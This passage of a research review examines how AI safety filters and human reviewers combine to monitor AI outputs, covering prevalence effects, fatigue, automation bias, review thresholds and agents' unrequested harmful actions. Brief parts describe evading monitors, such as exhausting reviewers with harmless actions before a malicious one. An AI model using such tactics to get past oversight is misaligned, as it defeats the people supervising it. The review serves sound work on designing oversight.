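When that probability was 50%, GPT-4o did no better than chance, and people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by copying the AI. People gave too much weight to their own impressions and spent less time on statements the AI was confident about. The best policy was therefore to automate decisions at both extremes of the probability range and send people the statements in between.

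The formula for the review band gives a similar answer. In this experiment both kinds of error count equally and reviews are free, so a reviewer who is right 62% of the time on both true and false statements would have a band from 38% to 62%. The measured band is somewhat wider, partly because people became more accurate as the AI's probability moved away from 50%.

A second stage with new participants confirmed the prediction:

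| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | about 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Giving people the final decision on every statement was worse than leaving them out. Nearly all the benefit of combining people and the AI came from dividing the cases between them. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

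In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The best policy would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They based this estimate on how the original participants behaved, so it doesn't account for people who have become better at the task or have better tools.

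The weakest result comes from the most varied test. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 items covering general knowledge, factual claims, long documents and the detection of deception. They left out one set that was too easy for the AI and used 40% of the remaining items to choose thresholds, which left 952 for the comparison. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 68.9% of these correctly, and the majority vote of untrained people was correct on 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%.

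The difference is about four answers out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting such a gain, so the result is compatible with no benefit. But people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a system that could identify those items would have gained nearly nine percentage points.

GPT-5-mini's confidence failed to identify the cases where people could have helped, for two reasons. First, the model was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so many of those cases never reached a person. Second, the items it had low confidence in tended to be hard for people too. Handing over a hard question helps only if the person is more likely to get it right, but on a test set of 122 of these items, unaided people scored 28.4% and the AI 37.7%.

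On the deception items, which are the closest to AI monitoring, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But people and the AI made different mistakes. People noticed manipulation and familiar signs of fraud, whereas the AI was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. This suggests that the type of case may be a better basis than the filter's confidence for deciding which outputs go to a person.

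All three experiments used members of the public, and a security engineer reviewing an agent's commands might do much better. The experiments also counted every error equally. In monitoring, a gain of one or two percentage points in accuracy could be very valuable if it came from catching serious harm, but worthless if it came from clearing a few more harmless outputs.

An older experiment sorted cases by kind. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to decide in advance where a filter for abusive comments could be trusted. The workers searched for a keyword, looked at the filter's decisions on comments containing it, and wrote a rule if those decisions seemed reliable. The filter could then act only on comments that matched a rule.

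Combining the filter with keyword rules raised the filter's precision. When the filter had learned from comments in the same community, the combination also beat rules that flagged every comment containing a given keyword. When its training data came from elsewhere, the keyword rules alone did better. Lai and colleagues had reason to focus on precision, since moderators of a Reddit forum had asked them to shut down an earlier filter that raised too many false alarms. But they did not count the abusive comments that no rule covered, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much abuse the combination missed.

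### Limiting errors among released answers

The methods so far are meant to find the cases where a person would help. An operator may instead want a guarantee about the outputs that no person sees. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a way to obtain one.

In their system, one AI model writes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it. If the score is below a threshold, the first model revises the answer and tries again. Answers that reach the threshold within a fixed number of attempts go out without human review, and experts handle the other tasks. The operator has to choose the threshold and the number of attempts so that errors among the released answers stay below a tolerance, such as 5%:

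1. Run the system on pilot tasks, using a threshold picked at random for each, and have experts mark every answer that passes as right or wrong.
2. For each combination of threshold and attempt limit, calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the tolerance.
3. Approve only combinations for which that probability is very low. The test becomes stricter as the number of combinations grows, which keeps the chance of approving any bad one below a chosen level, such as 10%.
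4. Use the approved combination that releases the most answers. If there isn't one, send every task to an expert.

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, using corrected benchmark answers in place of experts' judgements. With a 5% tolerance and 1,000 evaluated answers, the system released only 2.50% of answers on average, because it approved no combination in 27 of 30 trials. With 5,000 evaluated answers, the share rose to 24.17%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well within the tolerance.

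A simpler approach is to trust the verifier when it gives several high scores in a row. With thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, this released 76.9% to 86.9% of answers, but 5.7% to 8.2% of those were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores in a row kept errors down but released only 1.3% of answers. The operator could not tell from the verifier's scores alone which setting was safe.

The guarantee requires many expert evaluations. If marking an answer takes an expert as long as doing the task, experts recover the time spent on 5,000 evaluations only after about 20,700 further tasks. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the tolerance. In a simulation with a 10% tolerance, a system with a true error rate of 5% needed 600 evaluations to reach its target level of automation, and one with a rate of 9% needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid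 this growth by running the AI more often in place of expert judgements.

The guarantee also rests on assumptions that may not hold in monitoring. The pilot tasks must be independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the live ones, both AI models must stay unchanged, and the experts' marks define what counts as an error. A software update voids the guarantee until the operator repeats the pilot. A change in what users ask for may also void it, and so may an attacker who looks for outputs that the verifier scores too highly.

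Finally, the error rate among released answers is different from the miss rate. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a filter that released everything would meet a 5% tolerance and miss every harmful output. A useful tolerance must be far lower. The filter in the first section's table released 9,712 outputs, of which 10, or about 0.1%, were harmful. To show with 90% confidence that a single rule's rate is below 0.1%, experts would have to examine about 2,300 released outputs and find none harmful.

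## How the review queue changes the reviewer's judgement

The reviewer's catch rate $s$ and false rejection rate $f$ depend on the filter, although the formula for the review band treats them as fixed. The filter determines how often the reviewer sees a harmful case, how many cases the reviewer has to judge, and what the reviewer already believes about each one.

Much of the evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a cancer in a mammogram. Reading an agent's commands takes a different skill, so the exact numbers probably don't carry over. But in both kinds of work, a person looks through many harmless cases to find an occasional harmful one.

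### When harmful cases are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory search task in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half of the cases contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The paper also describes a test in a working clinic, where trained readers missed a known cancer 30% of the time when researchers placed it among their normal cases.

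People could miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is how well a person can tell harmful cases from harmless ones. The *criterion*, written $c$, is the person's own threshold for calling a case harmful:

$$d' = z(s) - z(f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(s) + z(f)\,]$$

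Here $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who misses 11% of harmful cases and wrongly rejects 11% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of about 2.5 and a criterion of 0. If the criterion rises to 0.75 and sensitivity stays the same, the reviewer misses 31% of harmful cases and wrongly rejects 2% of harmless ones.

When targets are rare, the main effect is on people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change.

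Some of this caution is reasonable, since weak evidence should count for less when harm is unlikely. But a reviewer can easily become too cautious. Suppose 1% of cases are harmful and a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, as in the last section's example. The best criterion for the reviewer above would then give a miss rate of about 16%, roughly half of 31%.

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, the feedback is nearly always that there was nothing to find, so people stop expecting to find anything. Programmers who approve an agent's commands may be in this position, because each command that runs without trouble seems to confirm that they were right to approve it.

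Content moderators often don't find out whether they were right. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A moderator who sees fewer and fewer threats might likewise start to count rude posts as threats.

The real shift in the criterion is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Few of the experiments had targets in less than 1% of cases, but harmful outputs may well be rarer than that in AI monitoring. Professional experience made no reliable difference to the effect.

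Boredom may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people's searches for a letter T among Ls. After one in four searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People made more mistakes when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in most of the analyses. But Dewis and colleagues didn't control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the mistakes.

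### Making harmful cases commoner

A filter can reduce the prevalence effect because most of the outputs it removes are harmless. In the first section's table, 1% of all outputs are harmful, but about 31% of flagged outputs are. If Wolfe's results carried over exactly, a reviewer would miss 30% of the harmful cases in the unfiltered stream but only 7% to 16% of those in the queue.

The threshold therefore affects both how much people have to review and how well they review it. At the lower threshold in the same example, the filter flags 1,086 outputs, of which 96 (less than 9%) are harmful. This puts the reviewer back in the conditions where people missed about 16% of targets. The filter misses fewer harmful outputs at this threshold, but the reviewer may miss more of the ones it flags.

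A filter that can also block makes harmful cases rarer in the review queue. With the careful reviewer in the last section, the best policy was to block everything with more than an 8.5% chance of harm. If the filter's probabilities are accurate, less than 8.5% of the queue is harmful, and possibly far less. People miss the most when harmful cases are rare, so a queue of the cases that seem most worth their time also makes them more likely to miss harm. An operator who measures $s$ on a test set where half the cases are harmful will probably overestimate it and set the review band too wide.

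Filtering can also make the remaining cases harder to judge, because the harmless outputs that a filter flags tend to resemble harmful ones. The experiments on prevalence usually varied how often targets appeared, but not how hard they were to recognise. The benefit of a queue with a higher share of harmful outputs may therefore be smaller than expected from Wolfe's figures.

One experiment with an AI assistant found no benefit. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, showed 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or publicly announcing that the user was travelling, went beyond those tasks.

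One group of people decided on all 18 actions, including seven that went too far. For a second group, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions and escalated the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. This raised the share of overreaching actions in the queue from 39% to 70%, but the second group blocked 53.9% of them, compared with 59.6% in the first group. The groups had only 34 and 44 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

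The overreaching actions were already common in the full queue, so there may have been little prevalence effect to remove. People also seem to have approved some of these actions because they welcomed them. More than 80% of each group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't call for it. A better filter wouldn't change that decision, because the reviewer doesn't regard the action as harmful.

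A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and chose "ask" 81% of the time. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, mainly because people approved two thirds of those their own rules sent back to them. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment doesn't test that explanation.

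### Placing known test cases in the queue

Another way to make harmful cases more common is to add test cases. Many countries require airports to insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Operators of AI monitoring could similarly add commands or posts known to be harmful to the review queue, provided that a test command never runs, even if the reviewer approves it.

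In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. The T, their target, appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary searches. Scattering 50 extra searches, each with a known target, among the ordinary ones raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%, and people then found more of the ordinary targets. Grouping the extra searches in a block halfway through, with targets in half of them, worked about as well.

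The benefit was limited to the kinds of target in the tests. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every test case contained the same letter, people got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the more common test target, which may explain the difference.

In a fourth experiment, the test cases helped whether or not people learned the right answer after each one. Most of the test cases contained a target, and people found 78.9% of these targets, up from 70.5%. Becker and colleagues conclude that the test cases work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend telling reviewers the right answer, because a test case that the reviewer overlooks can't have that effect.

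If the same holds for AI monitoring, the test cases need to cover every important kind of harm. Reviewers whose test cases are all deletions may get no better at noticing data leaks, and they won't get better at noticing kinds of harm that nobody thought to include. Tests also take up review capacity. Raising the harmful share of a queue from 1% to 10% takes 100 test cases for every 1,000 real ones. In return, the operator gets an estimate of $s$ under working conditions, at least for the kinds of harm in the tests.

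The evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. These bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their task was so easy that people rarely raised a false alarm in any condition.

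Test cases may also offer little to organisations that already have two people check every case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over double screening. They may still be worthwhile where only one person reviews, because a few test cases cost much less than a second reviewer.

Changing what reviewers believe about their own performance takes even less effort. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. Those participants then missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity didn't change, so the feedback had only lowered their criterion for reporting a cancer. Stressing the medical importance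 of the task also reduced misses, without deceiving anyone.

### When there are many cases

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, described in the first section, harm was rare and the volume of prompts was large. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with the dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

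The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, compared with 89% for the filter, and their refusal rate fell over the session. Testers who met the command early refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The filter's rate stayed the same however long the session was.

Fatigue is one explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%. Another is the prevalence effect, because a tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next to be harmless too. The group that met the command late may also have included more careless testers, since those who clicked through quickly could have reached 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic didn't report how many testers were in each group.

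Early in a session, when testers had answered few prompts, only about 17% rejected the dangerous command. That rate fell as they answered more prompts, but the decline matters less than the low starting point. Cutting the number of prompts might have kept these testers' rejection rate at 17%, which is still far too low for a safeguard.

The mock environment, Anthropic's commercial interest and the choice of testers all limit how far the 13.6% applies elsewhere. The testers stood in for ordinary users, who approve commands while trying to get something else done. A trained reviewer who only checks commands might catch many more. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline in attention often seen in laboratories may not occur when professionals read real mammograms.

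Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These users had real work at stake, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they had chosen their own settings, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

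According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of its plans, so they don't approve everything out of habit. A plan usually covers many actions and describes the work in terms that users can compare with what they wanted. However, users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. The figures don't show how many rejected plans were dangerous, or whether users catch more harm by reading plans than by reviewing single actions.

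The content of a prompt matters as well as the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with people's files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script may contain any code, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully can't tell from it whether the command is safe.

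Reviewers who are careful in one kind of review aren't necessarily careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

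Developers who were aware of the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though heavier use could explain part of it. Developers who inspected diffs (lists of the exact changes to a file) were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files without close review. The answers are self-reported, so they may understate how often developers approve actions without close review.

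Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reviewing the information in permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a user trusts the agent. An operator who trains a filter on past approvals, or uses them to write exceptions, may build careless decisions into the filter.

### Escalating less to catch more

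If each extra case makes a reviewer less attentive to the others, sending the reviewer more cases can let more harm through. Turan (2026) explored this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulation based on 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or a block. An automated filter gave each action a risk score, allowed those below a threshold and sent the rest to a reviewer.

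A simulated reviewer then judged the escalated actions. The chance that the reviewer caught a dangerous one was

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\;\ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything until $\ell$ reaches $C$. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

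| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating everything is worse than escalating about two thirds of the actions. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions makes no mistakes on the first 25, becomes less accurate over the next 40, and catches only one in five of the dangerous actions among the last 60.

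The formula also shows when an extra review does more harm than good. Suppose the reviewer is past capacity and 10 dangerous actions are still to come, all before the catch rate reaches its minimum. One more review lowers the chance of catching each of them by 0.02, which adds 0.2 expected misses. The extra review is worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous action that the filter would otherwise allow. This is the displacement cost from the last section, except that the extra review uses up attention instead of time.

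All of this depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. If a reviewer's catch rate stayed constant, escalating everything would always let the least harm through, because even a poor reviewer stops some of the actions the filter would have allowed. The assumed reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers after a break. Turan presents the result as a reason to measure fatigue in real reviewers and doesn't claim that they follow this curve.

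Anthropic's figures allow a rough check with real people. Suppose a user refuses 17% of dangerous commands among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and that the number of prompts alone causes the drop. If a session has 100 commands, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, a user who sees them all refuses about 11% of the dangerous ones. A filter that sends the user only 50 commands would lead to more dangerous commands being refused if those 50 included more than about 65% of the dangerous ones. So escalating less could help these users too, but it couldn't raise the share of dangerous commands they refuse above 17%.

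An attacker could deliberately wear the reviewer out with a series of harmless actions before attempting a malicious one, as in another of Turan's simulations. After 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time if the filter escalates 88% of them. If the filter escalates only 26%, the reviewer sees so few that the attack fails until there have been about 100. By about 250, the success rate reaches 80% at either escalation rate.

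The second policy works only if the filter still escalates the malicious action. A filter with a higher threshold is less likely to do so, and the reviewer never sees an action that the filter allows. The simulation therefore supports improving the filter more than it supports just raising the threshold.

### Following the filter's verdict

Reviewers often know the filter's result before they make up their own minds. This can lead to automation bias, in which people follow a machine's output even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Much of the research concerns cancer-screening software that draws a box around a suspicious area of a mammogram.

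Kunar trained students to find cancers in 1,000 mammograms, 10% of which contained one. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a box marking it, 20% had a box in the wrong place and 20% had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box. Students missed few cancers when the box was in the right place but many more when it was in the wrong place or missing. Boxes on healthy images also led them to report cancers that weren't there.

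Part of that pattern would appear even if people used the prompts sensibly, since a correct prompt is useful information. Comparisons with people working without prompts provide stronger evidence of automation bias. In earlier experiments by Kunar and others, people missed more cancers when a prompt was wrong or missing than when they worked without the software.

Kunar compared three ways to present the boxes, in two experiments:

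| Experiment | When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| First | Only if the student asked, after a first judgement | 32% | 17% |
| Second | With the image | 29% | no reliable difference |
| Second | Always, after a first judgement | 21% | no reliable difference |

Making students judge the image first reduced misses without a reliable increase in false alarms. Leaving the boxes optional worked less well because students asked for them only 34% of the time. With optional boxes, they missed more cancers but also raised fewer false alarms.

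When the software was right, the delay led students to miss more cancers. They missed 11% of correctly marked cancers if they had judged the image first, compared with 6% if the box was there from the start. Some may have been reluctant to change their first answer. The more reliable the prompts are, the weaker the case for delaying them. If a filter is nearly always right about one kind of harm, reviewers might therefore see its verdict on those cases at once and on the others only after a delay.

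Judging first could also make reviewers careless if they know a prompt will follow. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image on their first pass when they expected the software to check it afterwards. In Kunar's own experiment, this effect did not cancel out the benefit of judging first. But the participants were students who searched for a few hours in a laboratory, and the habit might grow over months of real work.

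### Hiding, showing or grading the score

Even when the filter's score is hidden, reviewers know that a case is in the queue because the filter escalated it as suspicious. The operator can weaken this signal by mixing in outputs that the filter would have allowed. This takes review capacity and makes harmful cases rarer in the queue, which could lead reviewers to miss a larger share of them (the prevalence effect). Adding test cases known to be harmful can offset that.

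If the operator does show a verdict, its wording matters. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the boxes with a short message beside the mammogram. The software was correct on two thirds of the images. Across four experiments with 152 students, the message was either definite ("Cancer Present") or tentative ("Cancer Likely"). It appeared either on suspicious images only or on every image, with the unsuspicious ones labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

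Students still tended to follow the software when there was no box to draw their eyes. This tendency was strongest when every image had a message, and students also missed more cancers overall in that condition. An explicit all-clear seems to make people stop looking sooner than no message does. Designers of a monitoring system should therefore be careful about labelling outputs "safe" if they still want a person to check them.

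The results for tentative wording were less expected. Students depended less on "Cancer Likely" than on "Cancer Present", but they didn't catch more cancers. They missed the fewest when the software showed definite messages on suspicious images only. Reducing people's dependence on a filter helps only if their own judgement is better than the filter's, and these students' judgement may not have been. It also remains unexplained why, in the experiment with tentative messages on suspicious images only, students missed more cancers when the software warned them than when it showed no message.

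A choice between "present" and "likely" is also a crude form of grading. The software used the same word for every suspicious image, so "likely" didn't help students tell strong warnings from weak ones. A properly graded warning would vary with the filter's score, with different levels for a 2% and a 50% chance of harm, for example. Patterson and Kunar cite a 2017 paper by Wolfe and two co-authors, which found that graded marks can be more effective than yes-or-no marks.

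In the fact-checking experiments described earlier, the AI's probability estimate added almost nothing on uncertain cases, while the quotations it had collected seemed to help less practised raters. For an agent's command, the equivalent evidence would be which files the command would delete, whether copies exist and what the user originally asked for. The reviewer could record a decision from this evidence before seeing the filter's score.

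## Error rates of the filter and the reviewer combined

The share of harmful outputs that a monitoring system stops depends on how it combines the filter's decision with the reviewer's. It may stop an output only when both flag it as harmful, or when either does. Doctors face the same choice when they order two tests for one disease. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call the first the AND rule and the second the OR rule.

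A review queue follows the AND rule when it blocks a flagged output only if the reviewer confirms the flag. The OR rule applies when a filter blocks commands by itself and a programmer also checks the commands it allows.

### The two arrangements

Let $s_1$ be the share of harmful outputs that the filter flags and $f_1$ the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Let $s_2$ and $f_2$ be the same shares for the reviewer. If the two make their mistakes independently, the combined rates are:

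| Rule | Harmful outputs stopped | Harmless outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree (AND) | $s_1 s_2$ | $f_1 f_2$ |
| Either is enough (OR) | $1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)$ | $1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$ |

Suppose the filter and the reviewer each catch 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. Under the AND rule, which stops an output only if both flag it, they stop 81% of harmful outputs and 0.04% of harmless ones. Under the OR rule, which stops an output if either flags it, they stop 99% of harmful outputs but also 3.96% of harmless ones, nearly the sum of their separate false alarm rates.

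Under the AND rule, the pair can never catch more than the weaker of the two would catch alone.

Suppose a filter checks a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 95% of the harmful outputs and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer's queue then holds 95 harmful outputs and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.9% of the queue is harmful.

The reviewer catches 80% of the harmful cases in the queue and wrongly rejects 2% of the harmless ones. Together, the filter and the reviewer stop 76 harmful outputs and about 100 harmless ones. Of the 24 harmful outputs that get through, the filter missed 5 and the reviewer released 19.

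Fanshawe and colleagues also describe a rule called "believe the extreme", under which doctors order the second test only when the first is inconclusive. The review band works this way. Suppose 40 of the harmful outputs and 50 of the harmless ones score high enough for the filter to block them without a review. The arrangements then compare as follows, if a miss costs as much as 1,000 reviews and a wrong block as much as 20, as in the earlier example of the review band:

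| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Harmful outputs stopped | Harmless outputs stopped | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks everything it flags | 0 | 95 | 5,000 | 105,000 |
| Both must agree | 5,095 | 76 | 100 | 31,000 |
| Either is enough | 995,000 | 99 | 24,900 | 1,500,000 |
| Review band | 5,005 | 84 | 149 | 24,000 |

The OR rule stops nearly all the harm, but to find four more harmful outputs, someone has to read the 995,000 that the filter allowed. A reviewer is also unlikely to keep catching 80% of harmful outputs when only one output in 200,000 is harmful. The OR rule is more practical when a second check costs very little or when someone will read the outputs anyway.

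The review band costs least here because the reviewer can no longer release any of the 40 most obviously harmful outputs. However, only 1.1% of the remaining queue is harmful, down from 1.9%, so the reviewer might catch less than 80% of the harmful outputs left in it.

### When a more sensitive filter stops less harm

An operator worried about the filter's five misses might lower its threshold. Suppose the filter then catches 99% of harmful outputs but raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. The queue grows to about 50,000 cases, of which only 99, or 0.2%, are harmful. If the extra work and the rarity of harm reduce the reviewer's catch rate to 60%, the filter and reviewer together stop only 59 harmful outputs instead of 76.

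The 60% is invented, but a much smaller drop in the reviewer's catch rate would cancel the benefit. The looser filter adds only four harmful outputs to the queue, so the reviewer has to catch at least 76 of the 99, or 77%, for the system to do as well as before. Even if the reviewer still caught 80%, the system would stop only about three more harmful outputs and would require 45,000 more reviews.

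A stricter filter might stop about as many harmful outputs with fewer reviews. Suppose the operator raises the threshold so that the filter catches 85% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The queue shrinks to about 1,085 cases, of which 7.8% are harmful. If the reviewer now catches 90% of the harmful cases, the filter and reviewer together stop 76 or 77 harmful outputs with about a fifth of the original reviews.

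In 1985, Sorkin and Woods modelled an alarm and its operator as two imperfect detectors whose errors are partly correlated. They showed that the alarm and operator together don't perform best at the threshold designers usually choose, which best balances the alarm's own misses and false alarms, because the threshold also affects how the operator works. They recommended taking the operator's workload into account when setting the threshold, and found that this could greatly improve the whole system's performance.

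A high threshold isn't always better. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe report experiments with student pilots that partly favoured the more sensitive alarm. But they also take from Sorkin and Woods's analysis that an alarm may help its operator only when false alarms are fairly rare. Frequent false alarms can produce a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly or stop responding.

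The pilots had to steer a simulated aircraft while watching a small traffic display for possible collisions. In one experiment, the alarm had 10 misses and 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the other, it had 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less readily with the more sensitive alarm, but they judged collisions more accurately and steered better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses seemed to be the more harmful error.

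The result may not apply to a review queue because the experiments differed from one in two ways. About half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so even the more sensitive alarm was right 72% of the time, whereas one flag in 500 is right in the loosened filter's queue. The pilots could also see all the traffic, so they could notice a collision that the alarm had missed, but a reviewer who sees only flagged outputs cannot notice what the filter missed.

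### Errors on the same cases

The formulas above assume that the filter and the reviewer make their errors independently. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers often assume this because it simplifies the mathematics, and because manufacturers typically don't report how one test's results depend on another's.

When errors are correlated, the formulas need a further term, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, includes. Let $k$ be the covariance of the two verdicts on harmful outputs. It measures how much more often the filter and the reviewer catch the same harmful outputs than they would by chance. The shares of harmful outputs stopped become

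$$\text{both agree: } s_1s_2+k \qquad\qquad \text{either is enough: } s_1+s_2-s_1s_2-k$$

If $k$ is positive, the AND rule catches more harm than the simple formula predicts, and the OR rule catches less by the same amount. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that this happens because the second test becomes better at catching cases the first one caught and worse at catching cases the first one missed.

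$k$ can also be negative. A PCR test detects a current coronavirus infection, while antibodies may take weeks to appear, by which time the PCR test is likely to be negative again. Either test alone would miss many people who have had the virus, but using both would catch more of them than if the tests' errors were independent. A filter that recognises hidden sabotage and a reviewer who recognises manipulation might complement each other in the same way.

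Anthropic's study of paid testers provides joint results for 1,053 dangerous commands. The totals for the filter and the testers imply the following table:

| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that blocked a command only when both the filter and the tester judged it dangerous would have stopped 137 of the dangerous commands, or 13%. A system that let either one block a command would have stopped 943, or 90%. The filter alone stopped 89%, so adding the testers' vetoes would have raised detection by less than one percentage point.

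The testers refused 15% of the commands that the filter caught but only 5% of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of the filter's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the filter's 116 misses. They caught 6, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Some commands may have looked more harmless than others to both the filter and the testers.

The correlation coefficient for the table is only about 0.09, but the testers refused so few commands that it couldn't have been higher than 0.14, even if they had refused only commands that the filter also blocked. Fanshawe and colleagues note that the accuracy of each test limits how strongly the results can correlate. Operators should therefore also look at how many of the filter's misses the reviewer catches.

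The 13% may not apply to reviewers who handle escalated commands, because the testers' prompts didn't show what the filter had decided. People who know that a filter has flagged a command may examine it more closely. Their catch rate could then be far above 15%, and the pair's detection rate could approach, but under the AND rule not exceed, the filter's 89%. But if most flags are false alarms, reviewers may start to dismiss them.

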